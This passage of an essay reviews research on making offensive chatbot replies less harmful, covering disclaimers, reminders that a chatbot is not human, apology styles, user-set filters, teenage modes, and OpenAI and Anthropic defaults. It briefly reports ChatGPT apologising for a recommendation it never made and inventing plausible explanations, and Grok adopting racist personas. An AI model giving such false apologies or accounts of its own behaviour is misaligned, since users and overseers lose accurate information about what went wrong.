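An acknowledgement like BlenderBot 3's obtains users' consent in advance, which makes an offence less serious on Feinberg's account. But it covers anything the chatbot might write, so users have little idea what they are accepting. Someone who agrees that a chatbot might offend them has hardly agreed to a slur in an answer about gardening. A label saying that a character is invented bears more directly on motive, because it makes clear that nobody holds the opinion the character expressed. The line about mistakes covers factual errors and gives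 users no reason to expect an insult. A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether that line is even enough to stop people from treating a chatbot as human, since the tendency is deep-seated.

No experiment seems to have tested whether such notices reduce distress from offensive replies. The closest evidence is another study by Bigman and colleagues, in which 737 people read one of two descriptions of the same biased hiring algorithm. One description called it a tool that performs calculations, and the other compared it to a human being with tastes and opinions of its own. People who read the tool description rated the algorithm as less prejudiced (46 points out of 100, against 60), but outrage was 52 points in both groups.

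Bigman and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled out. A humanlike algorithm seems more prejudiced, but people also tend to trust humanlike machines more and forgive them more readily. If so, a notice that stressed the chatbot's mechanical nature would remove both a reason for anger and a reason for forgiveness. The notice would be easy to display and would correct any false belief that a person was typing, but it probably wouldn't make an insult much less offensive.

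### Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Legislators acted after reports linked chatbots to suicides, hoping to prevent emotional dependence. Any reduction in offence would be a side benefit.

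The article describes a February 2026 opinion paper by two American researchers, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who doubt that reminders will achieve even their main purpose. They point to studies showing that people in relationships with chatbots already know they aren't talking to a human and become attached anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) similarly found that conversations mattered emotionally to users who knew they were artificial. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or gossip. Since confiding in someone tends to increase closeness, a reminder could strengthen the attachment.

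Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also object that a reminder may make a lonely person feel lonelier by repeating that their only confidant isn't human. They fear that, in extreme cases, reminders could contribute to suicidal thoughts, citing one young person's final message. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) expressed a milder form of this sadness about venting to an AI, saying "it feels like I have no one else". No reminder prompted that remark, so it shows that the thought is painful but not that reminders make people think it more often.

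In Kleinert and colleagues' research, the AI label reduced closeness, which partly conflicts with the claim that knowing the truth doesn't weaken attachment. Both can be true if a label matters most when people first meet a chatbot and are deciding how much to invest in it. By the hundredth conversation, the user is already attached and learns nothing from the label. This would favour a clear statement at the start over a reminder every few hours, though nobody seems to have compared the two.

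There is also a case for telling users explicitly what a chatbot is. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who disclosed more to chatbots they used for companionship had lower well-being. It recommends that systems which invite such disclosure make clear that the chatbot isn't a person, has no feelings and can't replace human care. The finding is a correlation, and unhappy people may disclose more. But concealing what a chatbot is would be hard to defend even if it made users feel better.

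Timing and wording may matter more than the number of reminders. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect a reminder to do less harm in an ordinary conversation than when someone is describing their loneliness. They want research on when to send and pause reminders and, according to Michigan State University (2026), on how best to phrase them. Reminders sent on a fixed timer can interrupt a confession, and they will rarely coincide with an insult, when a reminder about motive would be most relevant.

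### Which apology people choose

Unlike a notice, an apology follows the offensive text. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) write that an apology can comfort the person it addresses, show that the offender accepts a shared standard of behaviour, and provide information about what went wrong. They report that early experiments with apologising robots had mixed results. In one, an apology made the robot likeable again but did less to restore its apparent intelligence.

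Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared apologies for three kinds of chatbot error: a biased answer, a wrong booking time and a citation of an article that doesn't exist. Their 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In the conversation with the biased answer, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggests nursing or teaching. She asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy, and says she is interested in engineering.

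Participants then saw two of three apologies and chose the one they preferred. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The empathic one acknowledged that a biased recommendation "can limit people's choice in unfair ways". The explanatory one attributed the chatbot's biased assumption to stereotypes in its training data. The same corrected answer, such as a list of engineering fields, followed every apology. The table shows which apology people preferred in each pairing, after correction for multiple comparisons.

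| Error | Empathic or rote | Explanatory or rote | Empathic or explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased career advice | Empathic | No clear preference | Empathic |
| Wrong booking time | Empathic | Explanatory | Explanatory |
| Invented article | No clear preference | No clear preference | No clear preference |

Explanatory apologies were the most popular overall, but for the biased answer an explanation did not clearly beat a bare "I'm sorry". Some participants thought the explanation justified the chatbot's sexism or shifted the blame to the training data. Across all three errors, about 12% of people who rejected an explanatory apology said it made excuses. The cause of a biased answer is part of what makes it offensive, unlike the cause of a late booking, which is innocent and which people want to know.

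Ashktorab and colleagues tested only one explanation of bias, and it repeated the assumption that a woman would want to teach, so a different explanation might have worked better. They recommend acknowledging the harm, taking clear responsibility, and giving the context without excusing the behaviour. The empathic apology also had critics, some of whom found it patronising or thought its emotion was false.

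The error was also mild. Participants rated the biased answer 3.27 out of 7 on average for how angry they would be and whether they would stop using the chatbot, and 40% described it as a minor error. People might want something different after a racial slur, and Ashktorab and colleagues observe that a rote apology for serious harm can be insulting.

In this experiment, people who see no mind in a chatbot were slightly more likely to choose the empathic apology, although one might expect them to dismiss its sympathy as empty. But the researchers examined eight personal characteristics for each of the three apologies, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance.

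### Preferring an apology and feeling less hurt

These choices don't show that any of the apologies made anyone feel better. Participants were imagining themselves in Alice's place, and nobody measured their feelings before and after. The method itself also rules out an answer. Ashktorab and colleagues ranked the apologies with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a score and assumes that

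chance of choosing A over B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

Doubling every score leaves every chance the same, so the scores only compare the apologies with each other. No score marks the point where an apology is no better than saying nothing. The empathic apology would still come first if all three were useless or made the insult worse.

To find out whether an apology helps, researchers would have to show people an offensive reply and then randomly give them a corrected answer with an apology, the corrected answer alone, or neither. The group with the correction alone is essential because the correction may account for most of the improvement, which a comparison of different apologies couldn't show. Suppose negative feeling is 19 after the offensive reply, 16 after the correction alone, and 15 after the correction with an apology. The apology then accounts for 1 point of the 4-point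 improvement.

A chatbot's apology may also be untrue. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a new conversation in which ChatGPT went along with the user's last message and apologised for recommending a giraffe, which it had not done. Its explanations are no more reliable, because it can make up a plausible reason for a reply without any record of what caused it. A designer who wants users to have a true explanation should have staff write one or base it on the system's logs.

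The same problem affects promises. Harland and colleagues count both a commitment to reform and keeping that commitment as parts of an apology. A chatbot can easily produce the commitment, but unless something in the system changes, it may repeat the offence a few messages later. Replika's reviewers complained that the chatbot carried on after they had objected several times, and an apology before each new remark would have done little to console them. The system should promise to avoid a subject only if it has stored that instruction and will check later replies against it.

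## What happens when users set their own limits

A chatbot already offers a simple form of user control if it stores a user's instruction to avoid a subject and checks later replies against it. The argument for giving users more control is that people differ so much in what offends them that any single filter will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Personal settings can still fail if people never find them, misunderstand them, or use them to ask for something a company shouldn't provide.

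Studies of user-set limits have mostly measured whether people like the controls or feel in charge, not how distressed they are. Most of the studies were also about social media rather than chatbots.

### Five kinds of control

| Control | What the user does | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness threshold | Moves a slider or picks a level | What the scale measures |
| Topic switches | Turns categories on or off | What the company counts under each category |
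| List of permitted words | Exempts words or phrases from the filter | Which words set off the filter |
| Plain-language instructions | Describes what to avoid or allow | How to state the limit precisely, and how reliably the model will keep to it |
| Covering or rewriting | Describes unwanted material and how to alter it | That the text has changed, and how to see the original |

A slider is the quickest of these controls to set and probably the easiest to misread. Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) stress in *Recourse for Reclamation* that a toxicity score doesn't measure severity, so a slider marked "block only severe insults" would not work as labeled.

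In *Ignorance is not Bliss*, Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025) showed 23 disabled social media users mock-ups of several controls for hiding ableist comments, which demean disabled people. One slider hid a chosen percentage of these comments at random, and most participants thought this made no sense as protection. Another slider ran from mild to severe ableism, and one participant compared it to asking someone who had been punched in the face whether the punch was only mild.

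Most participants preferred separate switches for different types of ableism, such as slurs, sexual remarks and accusations of faking a disability. One man found patronising comments harder to bear than open hate because he could block a hateful stranger at once, but felt he had to stay and teach a patronising one. A severity slider would have hidden open hate before patronising comments, which was the wrong order for him. Switches are also easier than a slider to use with a screen reader or limited dexterity.

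Filter switches depend on sensible categories. Intel's Bleep, a tool that filters abuse in voice calls, put ableism and body shaming in one category. A participant who described herself as both fat and disabled objected that these are different problems, and that many disabilities have nothing to do with how a body looks.

Word lists are precise but take a lot of work. One participant kept adding new spellings of the same ableist phrase to her list of banned words. Another banned "herbal" to stop spam about herbal cures for her illness, then worried about losing comments on herbal tea. Lists of permitted words have a different drawback, which is that users can't exempt a word until they know it triggers the filter.

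### Exempting words from a toxicity filter

Chien and colleagues were concerned about filters blocking reclaimed slurs and harmless answers to questions such as "What is queer theory?", so they designed a system to avoid this. It used Perspective scores with two thresholds, showing replies that scored below 0.35 as usual and always hiding those that scored 0.7 or more.

For replies in between, the system showed the phrases that triggered the filter and the suspected kinds of toxicity, then let the user choose whether to see the reply. If the user declined, the system filtered those phrases for the rest of the session. A user who chose to see the reply could then exempt the phrases, keep filtering them or decide later.

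The software removed common words such as "the", scored every remaining phrase of two or three words, and used the highest score. An exemption could therefore be both too narrow and too broad. Exempting "queer theory" wouldn't exempt "queer history", but it would exempt "queer theory" even in a hostile sentence.

Thirty volunteers at Google DeepMind, recruited from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the social side of technology, tried the system. Each talked about identity for up to ten minutes with a chatbot based on Chinchilla, an early DeepMind language model. They also had a conversation with a fixed filter, which replaced every reply scoring 0.35 or more with "I don't know". The order of the two conversations was random. Chien and colleagues excluded three people who failed an attention check, leaving 27.

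When the system offered to show a flagged reply, participants accepted every time. They relaxed the filter for later replies in 68% of cases, declined in 15% and put off the decision in 17%. The adjustable filter intervened 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 times for the fixed one. Usability, measured by a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, averaged 66.8 with the adjustable filter and 58.9 with the fixed one, an estimated difference of 7.9 points (confidence interval 2.6 to 13.8).

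Oddly, the adjustable version made people feel less in control. Their agreement that they could modify the chatbot's responses was 0.81 points lower on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that having the choice raised expectations that the chatbot did not meet. People could unblock a reply but not change its content, and the model was hard to control in other ways. In two conversations, it wrote in Chinese and did not switch to English when asked.

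Letting users choose may explain little of the improvement in usability. The adjustable filter also blocked fewer replies. A fixed filter with a threshold of 0.7 would have done the same without any input from users, but the pilot didn't include one. The pilot also didn't measure distress or ask participants about their backgrounds, so it can't show whether the system helped people who reclaim slurs. The preview made users read the offensive phrase to decide whether they wanted to read the reply containing it. Everyone accepted, perhaps out of the same curiosity that leads people to uncover blurred pictures on Instagram.

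Participants' comments are better evidence against the fixed filter than the scores are. One participant felt "stonewalled". Another got "I don't know" so often when asking about race and LGBT rights that the conversation turned to social class.

Chien and colleagues wanted later studies to involve the communities that filters serve worst. Heung and colleagues did this in focus groups with disabled people, though they used mock-ups and looked at social media rather than chatbots. Other researchers have since built systems that let users describe what they don't want to see, so users don't need to know what triggers a classifier.

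### Describing what to avoid

Some limits can't be expressed as a toxicity score or a word list. For *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people who found ordinary posts distressing. A woman who had recently had a miscarriage was devastated by a friend's pregnancy announcement. A man recovering from binge eating wanted to see photographs of his friends at restaurants, but not the food in front of them. A toxicity classifier would flag neither kind of post, and blocking all such posts would cut both people off from their friends.

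DIY-MOD is a browser extension that alters posts on the discussion site Reddit. The user describes a sensitivity in ordinary language, and the software may reply with a question, such as whether a fear of jewellery covers all jewellery. The user then sets how strong the reaction is, whether the filter applies to text, images or both, and whether it lasts a day, a week or indefinitely.

When a post matches, an AI model predicts which kinds of alteration would best suit the user. The system produces the top few, usually three, and a model scores each for smoothness, faithfulness to the original and likely relief to the user. It subtracts points for bad taste, such as turning a war photograph into a charming cartoon. The user sees the best version, labelled as modified by DIY-MOD. For text, the system can blur words, rewrite a passage, or add a cover that explains what is beneath.

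Fifteen people with such sensitivities tried the extension in sessions of about an hour and said they felt more in control of what they saw. Some never came across the material they had asked it to alter. Twelve of them later compared pairs of altered posts, in which one post was the system's first choice and the other was one of its next four. They preferred the first choice 63% of the time for images and 79% for text, compared with 50% expected by chance.

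Blurring words often backfired, and one participant said it "makes me want to know more". People found it easier to move on when a cover came with an explanation of what it hid, which fits the earlier finding that people uncover fewer pictures when given a description of them. It was also easier when a harmless object replaced the upsetting one so completely that nothing seemed to be missing.

Neither study measured whether people were less distressed with DIY-MOD than without it. In a manual check, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh judged all the sampled text edits successful, but only about 89% of the image edits. One failure in nine is a lot for someone with a severe phobia; one interviewee had involuntarily thrown and broken a phone on seeing a centipede.

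Because a chatbot writes the text itself, users can simply tell it what to leave out. A user who dreads descriptions of drowning can say so, and the model can give the story a different accident. But *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) cites research showing that models don't consistently follow standing instructions, particularly over long conversations. Replika's "brother" setting had the same weakness and failed to stop the chatbot from flirting.

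### Threats hidden along with the hate

Several of the 23 participants in Heung and colleagues' study had a more serious worry. They feared that a filter that hid hate effectively would also hide warnings that someone meant to hurt them. Eight participants had received hateful messages involving death threats, suicide or self-harm. One said that somebody, perhaps the police, should hear about a serious threat. Another said that seeing hate speech, though unpleasant, helped him judge how dangerous the world was at the moment. Google put a disclaimer on Tune, its experimental toxicity slider for web browsers, for much the same reason.

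Heung and colleagues recommend that filters notify users of threats to their physical safety. They also advise covering hateful comments with a warning instead of removing them. Most participants liked such warnings because they could choose whether to read the comment, but most also admitted they would be tempted to look. One guessed she would look 80% of the time, and a couple wanted no button to reveal the comment. Some wanted the warning to name the type of ableism, while others thought that even the name would hurt on a bad day.

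Few wanted software to soften the insults. Participants called the rewritten comments fake and patronising, and one described the result as "diet ableism". Rewriting didn't change the harasser's intention, and everyone else could still read the original.

Most of these objections don't apply when a chatbot wrote the insult. There is no attacker, and no other readers have seen a harsher version, so removing or rewriting the insult hides nothing the user needs to know to stay safe.

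A filter that a user switches on against abuse can hide threats when a chatbot passes on what other people wrote. An assistant summarising the user's inbox could omit a stalker's message or turn it into a polite complaint. It should tell the user that it has withheld a threat and who sent it, even if it doesn't repeat the words.

Participants also objected that personal filters leave the harasser unpunished and other users exposed. Similarly, if a chatbot insults users who didn't ask for it, a filter setting protects only those who find it, so the model still needs to be corrected.

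### Controls that few people use

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English speakers, most of them regular users of AI, about system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything. About 79% wanted some influence over these instructions, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More wanted to set preferences without writing a prompt (20%), pick from ready-made options (15%) or have the system adapt automatically (14%). One respondent did not want to "act as a developer for the AI", for fear of spoiling its answers.

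Those who wanted influence could choose several moments for it. The settings menu was the most popular choice (47%), followed by first use (38%), the start of a session (36%) and the start of a new chat (35%). Only 22% chose the moment when the chatbot does something unexpected, which is when Chien and colleagues' system interrupts. But users also discover at that moment that a limit exists, so a blocked reply could link to the relevant setting. This would inform users without making them answer a question mid-conversation.

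Users may want a control but not use it. Neumann and colleagues themselves cite evidence that most users never change a default. The invented figures from the first section can show how much this matters. In that example, a filter lowered expected harm per reply from 0.18 to 0.086 points for the ordinary user but raised it from 0.27 to about 1.25 for the novelist. Suppose one user in ten resembles the novelist.

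| Arrangement | Average expected harm per reply |
|---|---|
| Filter on for everyone | 0.203 |
| No filter | 0.189 |
| Filter on by default, and one novelist in five turns it off | 0.183 |
| Filter off by default, and one ordinary user in five turns it on | 0.172 |
| Everyone has the setting that suits them | 0.104 |

Harm would be about half of what a universal filter produces if everyone had the right setting. If only a fifth of the novelists turn the filter off, novelists as a group get only a fifth of that benefit. In that case the default matters more than the setting, and a company has to choose a default.

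A chatbot can ask people to choose their limits when they first use it, with two or three clearly described options. Unlike on social media, it can also often infer a user's preferences from their requests. A novelist who asks for a prison guard's taunts has shown that they want such language in that conversation, whatever their settings are. Settings are more useful for things a request doesn't reveal, such as a fear of drowning.

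Sharing filters can make them easier to set up. DIY-MOD lets users export their filters, and one participant looked forward to giving hers to a parent with the same phobia. Others thought their filters were too personal to share, or feared that people would judge them. A list of someone's traumas and fears is sensitive, so a company that keeps one has to protect it. DIY-MOD stores filters in the user's browser unless they choose to sync them between devices.

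Vague labels are easier to deal with. Participants in Heung and colleagues' study asked for a test button that would show what a filter was hiding, and a way to undo its mistakes. Both would suit a chatbot. For example, a setting called "mature language" could show three sample sentences that it allows and three that it blocks.

### Where personal taste should stop

Some limits shouldn't depend on the user's taste. Chien and colleagues' upper threshold allows for this, since a company can refuse to show material that might break the law while letting users decide about material that is only offensive. Deciding which material belongs in each group is harder.

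In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) let an image generator's limits vary by user for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexuality, shocking images and propaganda, but kept them the same for everyone on illegal, political and copyright-infringing material. They invented 1,000 users, with ages, genders, religions and health conditions, and used a language model to predict what each would tolerate. An image generator trained on these profiles suppressed more content for restrictive users and less for permissive ones.

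The profiles were not based on any real person's wishes, and the method risks stereotyping people. Davani and colleagues found that a person's country and moral values are poor predictors of what offends them. There is no obvious reason to expect religion to be a better one, so it would be safer to ask users directly.

Treating self-harm content as a matter of user preference is harder to defend. In Lei and colleagues' training data, the graphic picture is the preferred answer for a user whose profile indicates tolerance for self-harm content. But such pictures may most endanger the people who seek them out. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge a similar risk, that people could reverse a tool like theirs to highlight material that hurts them. Consent is therefore a weaker argument when the user is in crisis, as it is when a reply could hurt someone else.

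### Adult and teenage modes

Companies also set different limits for different age groups. Users control these limits only in a narrow sense, because adults must prove their age to change theirs and teenagers can't change them.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would let adults have sexually explicit conversations, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to release this adult mode in December, postponed it to early 2026, then shelved it in March without setting a new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the reasons, citing the Financial Times.

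One reason was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to make them produce it reliably. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also wrote about incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. The training had made the models permit more than intended. Similarly, when López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to decline political requests, it declined other requests too.

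Advisers also warned that explicit chats could foster unhealthy attachments, and one spoke of a "sexy suicide coach". Some staff doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and investors saw too little profit to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI said it would first research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment. That research would be valuable because erotica might make a lonely user worse off even when consent removes the objection that it is offensive.

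Age checks were another obstacle. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's software for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the software misjudges a tenth of each age group, it would let 10 teenagers into the adult version and put 90 adults in the teenage version. Those adults would make up half of the teenage version's 180 users, though they can appeal.

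OpenAI meanwhile tightened its limits for teenagers. In December 2025, it updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, for users under 18 (Curry, 2025, *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*). In March 2026, it released *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), a set of written policies that other companies can turn into classifiers. These policies give control to developers rather than to teenagers or their parents.

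A separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers followed on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it applies automatically to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* reports tighter limits on romantic or sexual chats and on material about suicide and self-harm. Parents can link their accounts and manage some features, but can't read private chats. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that the protections may not always work, partly because age estimates remain unreliable.

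Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that OpenAI announced further limits on 30 October. ChatGPT would no longer give teenagers practical information about weapons or security systems, even when their questions looked harmless. It would also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and would not reconstruct how an attacker obtained and used weapons, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". People could still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to recognise warning signs. OpenAI said the changes would start to take effect within weeks.

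The rule on mass attacks is the kind of outer limit Chien and colleagues had in mind. It makes sense if such details might help an imitator, but a historian or crime novelist cannot opt out of it. The same announcement said that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations that show a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI might suspend an account after several such conversations. The wording of the message that ends a conversation will matter, given how people in distress described being cut off.

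OpenAI also changed its age checks. Constantin reports that the software now continually checks for new signs of a user's age and can move someone to the teenage version at any time. Adults it misclassifies can confirm their age through Persona, a verification company. An adult who wants ordinary access may therefore have to give proof of age to a third party, which a simple switch doesn't require.

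Some age-based settings give adults more choice than teenagers. In ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, a safe-search filter hides explicit links. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* says the filter is on by default for teenagers and that some adults can turn it on or off.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

Adults can change their other settings only within rules they can't edit. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions in a "chain of command". Neither developers nor users can override OpenAI's basic rules. Developers who build products on the model can override some of the remaining defaults, and their instructions rank above users' instructions.

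When Neumann and colleagues compared products in 2025, OpenAI let users write custom instructions for ChatGPT, and Anthropic let them choose a writing style for Claude. Both features seemed to add text below the company's own prompt without changing it. If that prompt forbade slurs, a novelist could write "make the insults realistic" in the settings and still get a guard character who never uses one, and the settings would not show the conflict.

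Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, which makes its rules easier to check. Neumann and colleagues had to rely on user-compiled collections of ChatGPT's prompts. The published prompts also show how quickly a default can change. One version allowed creative writing on sexual or violent themes as long as it didn't directly promote harm, but within months a new version ruled out "graphic sexual or violent creative writing content". A novelist's prison scene could have gone from acceptable to forbidden even if the novelist hadn't changed any settings.

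In July 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, adopted racist personas, which the company blamed on unauthorised changes to the system prompt. Over one week, xAI removed a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, added a milder version, and deleted another line that had permitted vulgarity. Each change to these defaults affected what every user was likely to see, including people who had carefully chosen their own settings.

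Companies could at least tell users when this happens. In Neumann and colleagues' survey, 55% of those who answered the question wanted to see information about the system prompt whenever the company updated it. That information would have to describe the model's behaviour as well as quote the new text, because models don't always follow their prompts. The novelist would find being told that Claude will no longer write graphic violence more useful than seeing the instructions that caused the change.
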